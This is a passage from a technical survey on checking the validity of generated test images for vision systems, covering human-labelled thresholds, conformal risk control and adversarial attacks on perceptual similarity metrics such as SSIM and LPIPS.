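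HiL-TV adds human labeling because the metrics alone lead to too many mistakes. The classifier labels the pairs it is confident enough about, and a person labels a random batch of the rest. The classifier then learns from the new labels and repeats the process. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* reports that this technique, called active learning, raised accuracy by 7.5% on average and precision (the share of accepted pairs that are valid) by 6.8%.

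| Dataset | Share labelled by people | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Power equipment | 20% | 96% |
| Power equipment | 40% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 98% |

The accuracy covers every pair that went through the loop, including those labelled by people, which count as correct by definition. If people label half of the CIFAR-10 pairs and overall accuracy is 96%, only about 92% of the automatic decisions are correct. A tester who labelled a random half and rejected the rest unseen would reach 92% overall, so HiL-TV saves some work on this dataset, but far less than the 96% accuracy suggests. It does much better on the power equipment, where roughly 95% of its own decisions are correct when people label a fifth of the pairs.

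Ghobari got these results by running the loop 720 times per dataset with different settings, and a tester would not know the best settings in advance. Choosing the metrics and the classifier also took human labels for 40% of the data, but the count of human effort includes only the part of those labels used to start the loop.

Ghobari also compared HiL-TV with two simpler validators, one that thresholds VIF and one that thresholds the VAE error. Both did worse than HiL-TV, with the VAE error failing badly on power equipment and VIF on CIFAR-10. More labels did not help them much, because labels can only move the threshold and cannot change what the metric measures.

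### Learning validity from human verdicts

In *DEEPNAQQAL*, Maryam and colleagues replaced hand-picked metrics with a trained validator, DeepNaqqal. To build it, they kept the feature-extraction layers of VGG16, a network already trained on ImageNet, and trained new final layers to classify images as "valid" or "invalid". The labels for digits and house numbers came from Riccio and Tonella's study. For ImageNet, Maryam's team generated 480 images and recruited 96 more raters.

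They trained on 70% of the images, tested on the rest and repeated this seven times. The last row below, calculated from Riccio and Tonella's counts, shows the score a tester would get by accepting every image. The ImageNet images were new, so those counts give no baseline for them.

| Validator | MNIST | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
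| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |
| Accepting every image | 96.0% | 80.9% | – |

DeepSVDD learns a sphere in feature space that encloses most of the training images and rejects any image that falls outside it. GPT-5.1, GPT-4o and LLaVA are language models that also accept images as input.

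DeepNaqqal is the only validator in the table that beats accepting every image on both digits and house numbers, but the margins are small. On MNIST, its lead of two percentage points amounts to three images in a test set of about 143. Only about six images in that set are invalid, too few to estimate a false acceptance rate.

Maryam and colleagues also trained the validator on a tenth of the data, and its accuracy on MNIST fell by only 1.4 points. They take this as a sign that it needs few labels. But a tenth of the MNIST training data is about 33 digits, perhaps one of them invalid. Because nearly every image in the test set is valid, a validator can score well without having learned much about invalid digits.

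Excluding the images on which raters disagreed makes the task look easier than it is, because a validator in use has to judge those images too. Raters disagreed on 22 of 500 MNIST images, but on 134 of the house-number images, more than a quarter. If DeepNaqqal were right about half of those 134, its accuracy on house numbers would fall from 86% to 76%.

All the digits used in training and testing came from 5s, and all the ImageNet pictures came from pizzas, so the results do not show how DeepNaqqal would judge a distorted 8 or an altered dog. The validator also does not check whether an image still matches its label. In Riccio and Tonella's data, 42% of SINVAD's valid digits no longer showed a 5, and a perfect validity test would still accept those digits.

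### Generators missing from the training data

New generators will produce kinds of damage that nobody has labelled yet. To simulate this, Maryam and colleagues trained DeepNaqqal on all the generators except one and tested it on the one left out. The baseline again comes from Riccio and Tonella's counts.

| Generator left out | MNIST: DeepNaqqal | Accept all | House numbers: DeepNaqqal | Accept all |
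|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 84% | 81% | 87% | 76% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 85% | 96% |
| SINVAD | 98% | 100% | 83% | 91% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 99% | 82% | 81% |
| DeepJanus | 99% | 100% | 74% | 61% |
| Average | 96% | 96% | 82% | 81% |

On generators missing from its training data, DeepNaqqal's average accuracy for digits is no better than that of accepting every image, and for house numbers it is only slightly better. Maryam and colleagues correctly call its performance on these generators the most stable of the seven validators, but most of the others do worse than accepting every image. DeepNaqqal's accuracy on DeepXplore's digits fell from 98% to 84% when its training data included no other digits from that generator. On DeepJanus's house numbers, its accuracy fell from 94% to 74%.

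Accuracy may understate the validator's usefulness, because it counts rejecting a valid image as equal to accepting an invalid one. The baseline accepts every image, so it never catches an invalid one. DeepNaqqal must catch some, since it beats the baseline on DeepXplore and DeepJanus, the two generators with the most invalid house numbers. However, it also rejects readable images from DLFuzz and SINVAD. A tester with plenty of spare images might be happy to lose some valid ones in order to remove invalid ones.

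How good the trade is depends on the false acceptance rate, the share of invalid images that are accepted, which can't be calculated from accuracy alone. Of the 76 house-number images from DeepJanus, 30 were invalid, and DeepNaqqal misjudged 20 of the 76. Its false acceptance rate could be anywhere from 0, if all 20 mistakes were rejected valid images, to 67%, if all 20 were accepted invalid ones.

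### Asking a language model

A language model doesn't need labelled failures from the generator, so unfamiliar damage might not be a problem for it. Maryam and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and LLaVA a written definition of validity for each dataset and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each image. Adding labelled examples in early trials made the verdicts worse, because the models repeated the examples' labels regardless of what the new image showed.

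All three models did worse on digits and house numbers than if they had accepted every image, and their errors varied by generator. GPT-5.1 agreed with people on 94% of the digits from DeepJanus and Feature Perturbations but on only 26% of those from DLFuzz. People could read all 99 DLFuzz digits, so the model must have rejected about 73 readable ones. LLaVA agreed with people on 96% of the DLFuzz digits but on only 32% of those from Feature Perturbations.

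The comparison is not quite fair to the models, which had to say whether an image was valid, while people chose which digit they saw or "not a handwritten digit". Someone can easily read a speckled 5 and still doubt that it is a proper example of a handwritten digit, and GPT-5.1 may have been judging something closer to realism. Asking the model to name the digit would give it the same question as the raters and also show when a 5 had become a 6. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, so a tester with a current model would need to repeat the experiment anyway and could change the question then.

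## Thresholds set from human performance, and the guarantee they give

A general validator has to judge every kind of damage a generator might cause. A tester can make the task easier by choosing one kind of change, such as frost on the lens, showing people photographs with more and more of it, and noting the metric score at which they start to make mistakes. The metric then only has to measure how far that change has gone. Hu, Marsso and colleagues set such limits for eight kinds of change in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022). They wanted a testable requirement for safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. Under this requirement, a change that does not affect people's decisions about an image should not affect the system's either.

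### From people's mistakes to a limit

Hu and colleagues took 50 image transformations from two standard software packages and compared them with a checklist of hazards in computer vision. Forty-five could represent a hazard, such as a camera that is out of focus, and 31 of those came in a continuous range of strengths. The researchers then chose eight that each represent a different hazard. They measured the strength of a change as

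visual change = 1 − VIF.

VIF estimates how much of the seed's detail survives, so the visual-change score runs from 0 for an untouched image to 1 for an image with no detail left. Hu and colleagues set the score to 0 if VIF exceeds 1, or if the change is invisible according to a second metric, the visual signal-to-noise ratio. They preferred this score to the transformation's settings because a setting that improves a dark photograph can wash out a bright one.

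For each transformation, the researchers altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs by random amounts. About 2,000 people recruited online saw images for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car. Five people judged each altered image and five judged each original, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. This gave 80,000 answers. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with four of the transformations.

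They then sorted the altered images by visual change, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. The accuracy limit is the point where a statistical test shows that people do worse than on the originals. A second limit is the point where people's answers stop matching those given for the originals, whether or not the original answers were correct.

| Change | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: same answer | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: same answer |
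|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Red, green and blue values altered | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

A visual change of 0.94 corresponds to a VIF of 0.06, so people could still pick out cars in compressed photographs that had lost almost all the detail VIF measures. With colour jitter, they began to make mistakes at a VIF of 0.52. This may be because VIF ignores colour and so underestimates the damage. No single VIF threshold suits all eight changes, because 0.52 would reject many blurred or noisy images that people can still recognise, while 0.06 would accept colour-jittered images far past the point where people begin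 to make mistakes.

The limits also depend on the photographs. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and already look blurry, and their limit for compression is 0.60 instead of 0.94. Hu and colleagues therefore apply each limit only to images from the same source. When they recalculated the curves from two random subsets, each containing 60% of the images, the results agreed with those from the full data. This is weak evidence of stability, because the full data include both subsets.

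The exact limits are uncertain. On ImageNet, the same answers give contrast limits of 0.77 for accuracy and 0.28 for consistency, but on CIFAR-10 the consistency limit is higher than the accuracy limit.

### Testing thirteen classifiers

To test a classifier, Hu and colleagues alter images by amounts up to the limit, then compare its accuracy on the altered images and the originals. None of the 13 classifiers they tested met the requirement with 95% confidence.

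That result sounds worse than it is, because the ImageNet classifiers lost only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy. With Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, and the standard error of the difference was 0.61 points. To pass, a classifier's accuracy on altered images must exceed its accuracy on the originals by 1.645 standard errors, or 1.0 point here. With that standard error, ResNet-50 would have needed about 100.5% accuracy on the noisy images.

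The CIFAR-10 classifiers lost between 0.8 and 8.0 points, which is much stronger evidence of a fault. Some of these weaknesses did not show up on a standard benchmark that uses five fixed strengths for each change. For example, RLAT ranked first of seven classifiers on the benchmark's compressed images, with 99.1% accuracy, but fifth on images compressed up to the human limit, with 94.4%. The benchmark had left out more heavily compressed images that people could still classify.

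### What an average can hide

The limit describes average human accuracy for one kind of change, applied at random strengths, so it does not guarantee that every image below it is readable. If 2% of the images in an interval have become unreadable, average accuracy may fall too little for the test to detect.

A smaller experiment can miss a larger drop in accuracy. Suppose people answer correctly for 95% of the originals, and each interval contains 250 answers. Ignoring the smoothing, accuracy has to fall to about 92% before the drop is statistically significant. With 50 answers per interval, it has to fall to 88%. A smaller experiment therefore produces a looser limit, although a cautious tester with little data would want a stricter one. An equivalence test, like the one Fazlija and colleagues used for ratings, would avoid this because the researcher would have to show that any drop is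 small.

Accuracy on the car task also misses some of the damage. About half of the photographs contained no car, so someone who can see nothing in an image may answer "no car" and be right. If a tenth of the images became unreadable and people gave that answer to all of them, measured accuracy would fall by only about five points.

These undetected drops matter for the ImageNet results, where a classifier's loss of half a point could come entirely from images that people would also get wrong. They matter less for RLAT, which lost 8 points when the contrast changed.

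### More kinds of change

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to 14 kinds of change and a harder task. The 7,718 participants chose among 16 classes, again after seeing each image for a fifth of a second. They gave about 70,000 answers on altered images and 50,000 on originals.

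Instead of setting a limit, Shen and colleagues plot accuracy against visual change from 0 to 1 and measure the area under the curve. They then compare people with a network using

index = 1 − (area by which people beat the network) / (area under the human curve).

An index of 1 means that the network at least matches people at every level of damage. None of the 21 networks reached 1 for accuracy under Gaussian noise. On glass blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.57, then 0.77 after further training on about 12,000 altered images. Developers could therefore reduce the weakness these tests exposed, at least for the kind of change used in the training.

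The human curves fall slowly at first and then steeply after a turning point. The turning point may be a better limit than the first significant drop, because collecting more answers should locate it more precisely without systematically moving it. Under Gaussian noise, the three best networks were more accurate than people once visual change passed 0.85, so a network can still correctly classify some images that people can no longer recognize.

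A new kind of image change does not always need a new experiment. Human performance curves were statistically indistinguishable among four kinds of noise, and also among five kinds of blur, so Shen and colleagues suggest reusing human data within each group. To test whether two changes belong in the same group, they show people pairs of altered images and ask whether the same program altered both. If people can only guess, one set of limits may serve for both changes.

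This works only for changes that VIF can measure. Shen and colleagues exclude geometric changes, so their limits do not apply to DeepJanus's bent strokes, and VIF is no better suited to pictures decoded from altered latent vectors. They also study average performance on random changes, which they distinguish from the worst case that an attacker looks for. The difference matters because, in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, people tolerated random changes as large as the targeted changes that altered what they saw.

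### Choosing the cutoff

The results also depend on how much human error a tester allows. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, leave out the image metric and measure the severity of a distortion by its effect on people:

severity score = (average logit on distorted images − average logit on originals) / (standard deviation on originals).

The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and a more negative score means a harder condition. Xu and colleagues applied this to existing data on 65 combinations of distortion and strength, with 16 classes and four participants per combination.

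A tester who requires no statistically detectable drop in human accuracy from the original images would use only 7 of the 65 combinations, while one who requires only that people beat chance would use 54. The second rule is far too weak for a certificate, because with 16 classes people could beat chance while misreading most of the images.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much people agreed in their mistakes, meaning how often they misread the same images. Under mild contrast changes and mild high-pass filtering, which keeps mainly fine detail, this agreement rose slightly as accuracy fell. It was much lower at the most severe levels, where accuracy was no better than chance. Some of the errors under mild distortion therefore come from particular images that many people misread. A tester could remove those images by having several people label each one, but a distortion limit based on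 average human performance would leave them in.

*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) sets SSIM limits for a different task, estimating motion and depth from video. The researchers tuned most of their 20 corruptions to an SSIM of about 0.7, but used about 0.2 for noise because SSIM penalises noise more heavily than blur. In 140 comparisons, participants saw a clean frame and three corrupted versions, with SSIM scores of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2, and chose the most "reasonably" corrupted one. Participants picked the researchers' level 87% of the time. The three levels were too far apart to show whether 0.7 is better than 0.6, and nobody had to identify anything in the picture. The study does support using a different threshold for noise than for other changes.

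### Checking a sample of accepted images

Thresholds set from human performance help a tester choose which images to accept. To estimate how many of the accepted images are invalid, people have to look at a sample of them.

Suppose a tester draws 300 accepted images at random and people judge all of them valid. If a share p of the accepted images were invalid, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

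p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099.

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the accepted images are invalid. When a sample contains no invalid images, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

| Images checked | Invalid images found | 95% upper bound on the invalid share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
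| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to some of the results on test generators. Riccio and Tonella used 20 ImageNet images per generator, so even with a perfect score, one in seven of a generator's images could be invalid.

This calculation does not use the metric, so the bound holds for any accepted set, even one chosen with a useless metric or without a metric. A good metric makes it more likely that all 300 images are valid.

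The bound covers the accepted set as a whole, so it does not certify any particular image. If the tester accepts 10,000 images, about 100 could be invalid, and the tester would not know which. The bound also applies only to the set that the sample came from. Extending it to next month's output means assuming that the seeds, generator and system under test will produce the same mix of images.

The tester also has to fix the threshold before drawing the sample. Someone who tries ten thresholds and reports the one that gave a clean sample has had ten chances to get one by luck. Allowing each threshold a 0.5% chance of error instead of 5% corrects for this, and raises the bound for 300 clean images to about 1.8%.

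Human mistakes also loosen the bound. If people would wrongly approve one invalid image in ten, the 1% bound becomes 1.1%. Disagreements between raters, which were common for the house numbers, are a bigger problem. A tester needs to decide in advance how to treat disputed images, and the safe choice is to count them as invalid.

### Failures contain more invalid images

Testers mostly keep the images that make the system fail, and this selection can greatly increase the invalid share. Take again a check that accepts 90% of valid images and 10% of invalid ones. If a share b of the incoming images is invalid, the invalid share after the check is

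0.1b / (0.1b + 0.9(1 − b)).

With b at 20%, 2.7% of the accepted images are invalid. With b at 60%, the figure is 14.3%.

Keeping only failures can raise b from 20% to 60%. Say a generator makes 800 valid images and 200 invalid ones. The system misclassifies 10% of the valid images, which gives 80 failures. If its answer differs from the seed's label on 60% of the invalid images, they add 120 failures. A stronger system might misclassify only 2% of the valid images but do no better on the invalid ones:

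| Images checked | Valid | Invalid | Invalid share before the check | Invalid share after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 20% | 2.7% |
| Failures of the weaker system | 80 | 120 | 60% | 14.3% |
| Failures of the stronger system | 16 | 120 | 88% | 45% |

The check has the same error rates in all three rows. In practice it might do worse on the failures, especially if it relies on a network similar to the one under test, because the same images could mislead both.

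The 300 images therefore have to come from the accepted failures. A clean sample from everything the check accepts is weak evidence about the failures, which are the small part that developers will investigate. Riccio and Tonella asked people to judge only images that had caused a misclassification, as did Maryam and colleagues. Each new version of the system also needs a new sample, since a better version has fewer valid failures.

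### Conformal risk control

Checking a sample shows how good a threshold is after the tester has chosen it. Conformal risk control, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, uses labelled examples to choose the threshold itself. The tester decides how much error to allow on average, and the method picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

(n × average loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

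Here n is the number of labelled examples, called the calibration set, α is the allowed error, and B is the largest possible loss on one example. To limit the false acceptance rate, the tester calibrates on invalid images only. The loss is 1 if the threshold accepts an image and 0 if it rejects it, so B is 1 and the rule becomes

(invalid images accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 199 invalid images and a limit of 5%, the threshold may accept at most nine of them. The next invalid image brings the total to 200, and even if the threshold accepts it, it accepts at most ten of the 200. If the new image is equally likely to be any of the 200, its chance of being accepted is at most 10/200, or 5%.

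Because of the extra 1 in the formula, a small calibration set can't guarantee a low false acceptance rate. People identified only 19 invalid MNIST digits in Riccio and Tonella's study. Those 19 images could guarantee a rate no lower than 1/20, or 5%, and only with a threshold that rejects all of them. Guaranteeing 1% takes at least 99 invalid images.

A weak metric does not undermine the guarantee. It makes the tester throw away more good images. Ghobari's results on pictures of power equipment give a rough idea of the cost. If the scores of valid and invalid images follow bell curves of equal width, with the separations estimated earlier, a false acceptance rate of 5% has these consequences:

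| Metric | Valid images kept |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of network features | 79% |
| VIF | 63% |
| PSNR | 28% |
| VAE rebuilding error | 6% |

The last metric is barely better than random selection, which would keep 5% of the valid images. PSNR might still be acceptable when generating images takes little compute, since it only requires generating about four times as many images as needed.

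The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so any one threshold can do worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a program that outlines growths in medical images, allowing it to miss 10% of the relevant pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, though some of this variation comes from the limited number of test images. A tester who wants 95% confidence in a single threshold still needs a separate sample.

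The method also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The false acceptance rate meets this condition, but the share of accepted images that are invalid does not. For example, a loose threshold might accept 100 images, two of them invalid (2%), while a stricter one accepts ten, one of them invalid (10%). Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the user sets.

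*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* describes another method, which does control the invalid share. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) compares each new image with a calibration set of invalid ones. In a simple version, the image receives the value

(1 + number of invalid calibration images that score at least as well) / (number of invalid calibration images + 1).

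A low value means that few invalid images score as well. For a batch of m new images and an allowed invalid share q, the program finds the largest k for which at least k images have values of qk/m or less, and accepts those images. With 199 invalid calibration images, the lowest possible value is 1/200, so in a batch of 1,000 with q at 5%, the program accepts either no images or at least 100. If it accepts exactly 100, each of them must outscore all 199 invalid images.

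The expected share of invalid images among those accepted is then at most 5%, whatever the mix of valid and invalid images in the batch. When more of the batch is invalid, the program accepts fewer images. The guarantee holds only if the new invalid images resemble the old ones.

Conformal risk control similarly requires calibration images to resemble future ones, a condition called exchangeability. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies the method to automatic controllers, defines this as a joint distribution that stays the same when the examples are reordered. Swapping calibration images with future ones would therefore leave the distribution unchanged. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) names exchangeability and the condition on the loss as the method's main limitations.

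Images from a test generator can easily violate exchangeability. DLFuzz's invalid images have too much noise, and a threshold calibrated to reject them may accept an almost blank image from DeepXplore. New seeds or a retrained classifier can also change which invalid images appear among the failures. DeepNaqqal did poorly on generators missing from its training data, which suggests that such differences are large enough to matter.

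*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) addresses data that do not meet the condition, and Angelopoulos and colleagues also extend their method to changing data. But any correction requires information about how the new images differ from the old ones, and a tester who has just switched generators has no such information until people label some of the new output.

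## Attacks on the metrics: what happens when a search can exploit the score

A threshold calibrated on one batch of images is reliable for another only if the batches are similar, and they may no longer be similar once a generator selects images by their scores. Suppose a metric wrongly gives a very high score to one in 10,000 variants of a seed image. A rating experiment with 500 variants has a 95% chance of including none of these, so the metric would look excellent. A generator that tries 50,000 variants will produce about five, and if it keeps only the best-scoring variants, it will likely keep those five. A search that repeatedly changes an image to raise its score can find such errors much faster.

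### The maximum differentiation competition

*Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) uses this kind of search to compare metrics. (It is unrelated to the metric called most apparent distortion, also abbreviated MAD.) A program holds metric A's score fixed and changes an image until metric B's score is as high as possible, then as low as possible. If people can easily tell the two resulting images apart, B measures something visible that A misses. The program then swaps the metrics, and the better metric is the one whose highest- and lowest-scoring images are easier to tell apart.

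A simple image shows how this works for MSE and SSIM. Its left half is flat grey, and its right half has strong contrast, like the patch (20, 20, 220, 220). A program can add noise to either half.

| Held fixed | Noise only in the flat half | Noise only in the high-contrast half |
|---|---|---|
| MSE of 100 | SSIM of 0.61 | SSIM of 0.995 |
| SSIM of 0.99 | MSE of 0.6 | MSE of 205 |

In the first row, both halves have noise of about 14 grey levels, which is much easier to see on the flat half. Only SSIM reflects this difference. In the second row, the flat half has noise of about 1 grey level, which nobody would notice, while the other half has noise of about 20 levels, which many people would. Here MSE separates the two halves, but SSIM does not. This matters for anyone who requires a generator to keep SSIM above 0.99, because a search that needs large changes to fool the classifier will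 tend to put them where SSIM penalises them least.

Wang and Simoncelli (2005) compared SSIM with MSE in an early trial with five participants and left an experiment with more images to future work. *Group MAD Competition* (Ma et al.) later selected images from a fixed set instead of synthesizing new ones. The set contained 94,880 distorted versions of 4,744 photographs, and a program picked the pairs that would best expose differences between 16 metrics. A tester could select pairs from a generator's past output in the same way.

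### Changes that reverse a metric's judgement

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used the human comparisons collected for LPIPS, in which people chose which of two distorted patches was closer to an original. They kept the 12,227 cases where everyone agreed. They then altered whichever patch the metric ranked closer until the ranking reversed. The main attack took up to 30 small steps and changed each pixel value by at most about 4 levels out of 255. Another attack changed a single pixel.

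| Metric | Agreed with people before | Reversed in 30 steps | Still agreed afterwards | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 80% | 24% | 61% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 38% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM | 83% | almost 100% | almost 0% | 31% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 78% | 20% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 90% | 88% | 11% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 72% | 67% |

The two "reversed" columns count only cases where the metric had originally agreed with people. LPIPS with AlexNet features was the most accurate metric before the 30-step attack, but after the attack plain pixel distance was three times as accurate as LPIPS. DISTS stayed accurate, so a metric can match human judgements and still resist this kind of attack. The one-pixel attack is especially relevant to test generators because it uses only the metric's output, as do the evolutionary searches in many generators.

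A reversal can also happen because the two patches had nearly equal scores before the attack. This probably explains many of the reversals for L2, which has no hidden features to exploit. The rates also depend on the images. On a second collection, at 256 by 256 pixels, the 30-step attack reversed 73% of LPIPS's correct rankings, 37% of SSIM's, 6% of L2's and 4% of DISTS's.

Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye, without a rating experiment, that people would not notice the changes. Their judgement is plausible for LPIPS with AlexNet features, where the typical change was 1.3 grey levels, the same size as the faintest noise in Liu and colleagues' visibility study.

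These attacks make a good image score worse, so a tester would reject some usable images. Ghildyal and Liu also demonstrate the reverse attack, in which a bad image scores well and the certificate fails, but the rates in the table do not measure it.

### Hardened versions of LPIPS

E-LPIPS, introduced by Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen in 2019, averages LPIPS over many randomly transformed copies of the images, so a change that affects the score only at one exact position should mostly average out. ST-LPIPS, by Ghildyal and Liu, modifies the network so that tiny shifts affect the score less.

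Ghildyal and Liu tested both on images built to fool ordinary LPIPS. They moved pixels slightly until LPIPS with AlexNet features reversed its ranking, and kept the 2,726 cases with the faintest changes. They checked how often other metrics reversed their rankings on the same images. In a stronger version, they added 20 steps of small changes to pixel values.

| Metric | Reversed by moved pixels | Reversed by the stronger version |
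|---|---|---|
| L2 | 4% | 12% |
| SSIM | 4% | 26% |
| DISTS | 6% | 33% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 6% | 43% |
| E-LPIPS | 21% | 33% |
| ST-LPIPS (AlexNet) | 4% | 13% |

E-LPIPS did worse than ordinary LPIPS with VGG features when the attack only moved pixels, and better when it also changed their values. A direct attack on ST-LPIPS reversed 82% of its correct rankings on 64-by-64 images from the second collection, almost as many as for ordinary LPIPS (85%), even though ST-LPIPS looks robust here. Resistance to images made for another metric is therefore weak evidence that a metric will withstand a search that targets it directly.

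In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) trained the metric on attacked images (adversarial training). They kept the AlexNet features fixed and refitted only the weights that combine them. An attack that changed one of the two patches by at most 8 grey levels lowered LPIPS's agreement with people from 69.8% to 59.9%, averaged over six kinds of distortion. R-LPIPS's agreement fell from 69.2% to 62.4%. Retraining therefore recovered about a quarter of the agreement that LPIPS lost under attack, but on attacked images from colouring programs, R-LPIPS did slightly worse than LPIPS.

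In a second experiment, Ghazanfari and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most 0.05 and pushed LPIPS above 0.5 on nearly all their test photographs, while R-LPIPS stayed far lower. They call the changes nearly imperceptible and conclude that the attack fooled LPIPS. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.05 is about 13 grey levels. Laidlaw and colleagues' participants noticed 39% of the noise attacks at a limit of 8 levels, so some of the high LPIPS scores may have correctly reflected visible changes.

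A metric that gives lower distances is also more lenient at any fixed limit. Ghazanfari and colleagues used two attacks on a classifier trained to resist LPIPS-limited attacks, setting a limit of 0.5 on either LPIPS or R-LPIPS. The classifier's accuracy under the two attacks was 26.6% and 9.8% with the LPIPS limit, but 4.3% and 0.2% with the R-LPIPS limit. They present this as evidence that R-LPIPS produces stronger attacks. A simpler explanation is that 0.5 on R-LPIPS allows larger changes. They show examples in which they consider the changes invisible, but without human ratings nobody can tell how many images changed too much. They also acknowledge that adversarial training gives no theoretical guarantee.

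### Raising the score of a bad image

Liu and colleagues attacked their own metric, A2SM, which scores images from 0 to 1 and correlated almost perfectly with their human ratings. They took images that already contained noise and added one more change of at most 0.005 of the pixel range, or 1.3 grey levels. They calculated this change to raise the score, which is the direction that matters for a certificate.

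| Noise already in the image (share of pixel range) | Average rise in score | Smallest and largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.002–0.167 |
| 0.01 | 0.183 | 0.117–0.297 |
| 0.02 | 0.197 | 0.139–0.269 |
| 0.04 | 0.165 | 0.111–0.251 |
| 0.08 | 0.089 | 0.048–0.154 |

The extra noise raised these images' scores by 0.09 to 0.20 on average, although it cannot have made them look cleaner. On the human scale, scores of 0.8 and above mean observers saw no difference at first. An image with visible noise and a score of 0.65 could therefore move to 0.85 and pass as unaltered. The attack took only one step, and a longer search would probably raise the scores further.

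Liu and colleagues conclude that A2SM is suitable for evaluating finished images but should not guide their generation. They recommend using traditional metrics to generate images and learned metrics to evaluate them. This is sensible, but it protects the tester only while the generator has no access to the learned score.

No-reference metrics have the same weakness. Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, used nine attacks to raise the scores of 15 metrics, mostly neural networks. On a common scale where scores before the attack ran from 0 to 1, the average increase ranged from 0.10 for MANIQA to 2.59 for FPR.

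MANIQA was robust on average, but its robustness depended on the type of attack. It did best against attacks that add one fixed pattern to every image, some of which even lowered its score. It ranked only twelfth of the 15 metrics against an attack that adjusts each image in repeated steps to raise its score. A generator that optimises a score is much more like this step-by-step attack, so a tester should not choose a metric by its average robustness.

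One of the nine attacks came from the maximum differentiation competition. It raised the quality score while holding MSE fixed, and it succeeded against all 15 metrics. Adding a PSNR limit to a no-reference score therefore does not prevent the search from exploiting that score. The benchmark did not include BRISQUE or NIQE. Antsiferova and colleagues measured the damage to the images with SSIM, PSNR and MSE instead of asking people.

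### Attacking a metric that the search cannot see

A generator may affect a metric's score without access to the metric. *SEGA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacked a no-reference metric using only other no-reference metrics. The program calculates how small changes to an image would affect the scores of three known metrics. It repeats the calculation on slightly noisy copies and averages the results, which removes quirks of the individual metrics. It then changes the image in the direction common to all three, skipping pixels where the change would be easy to see.

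When DBCNN was the hidden metric, its scores on one set of photographs before and after the attack had a rank correlation of only 0.56, compared with 0.75 for the best earlier attack. The average score moved by 10.5 points out of 100. The attack worked less well on LIQE, which has a different kind of network; the correlation there was 0.83.

The low correlation overstates the danger for a tester. The attack lowers scores above 50 and raises the others, which changes the ranking more than raising every score would. Only the increases could cause a tester to accept bad images, and the study does not report how many images crossed a threshold. On these photographs, the attacked images had an average SSIM of about 0.86 with their originals, so the changes may have been visible. The result does show that learned metrics share weaknesses, so a second learned metric is not an independent check.

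### SSIM as the search limit

*Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) builds SSIM into the search. The method looks for an image that the classifier gets wrong, subject to minimum values for SSIM's brightness term and its combined contrast-structure term. It adds a penalty when either term falls below its minimum and adjusts the penalties during the search. It can start from the seed or from the result of the elastic net attack, which keeps the total pixel change small.

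On MNIST, the elastic net attack and the SSIM attacks fooled a hardened classifier almost every time. In one example, two altered versions of a 3 are almost equally far from the original on L1, L2 and L∞. The elastic net version has an SSIM of 0.39 and is nearly unreadable, while the SSIM version has an SSIM of 0.58 and is still clearly a 3. On CIFAR-10, against the strongest of three defences, 4.5% of the elastic net attack's successful images had an SSIM below 0.7, compared with 0.65% for the SSIM attack.

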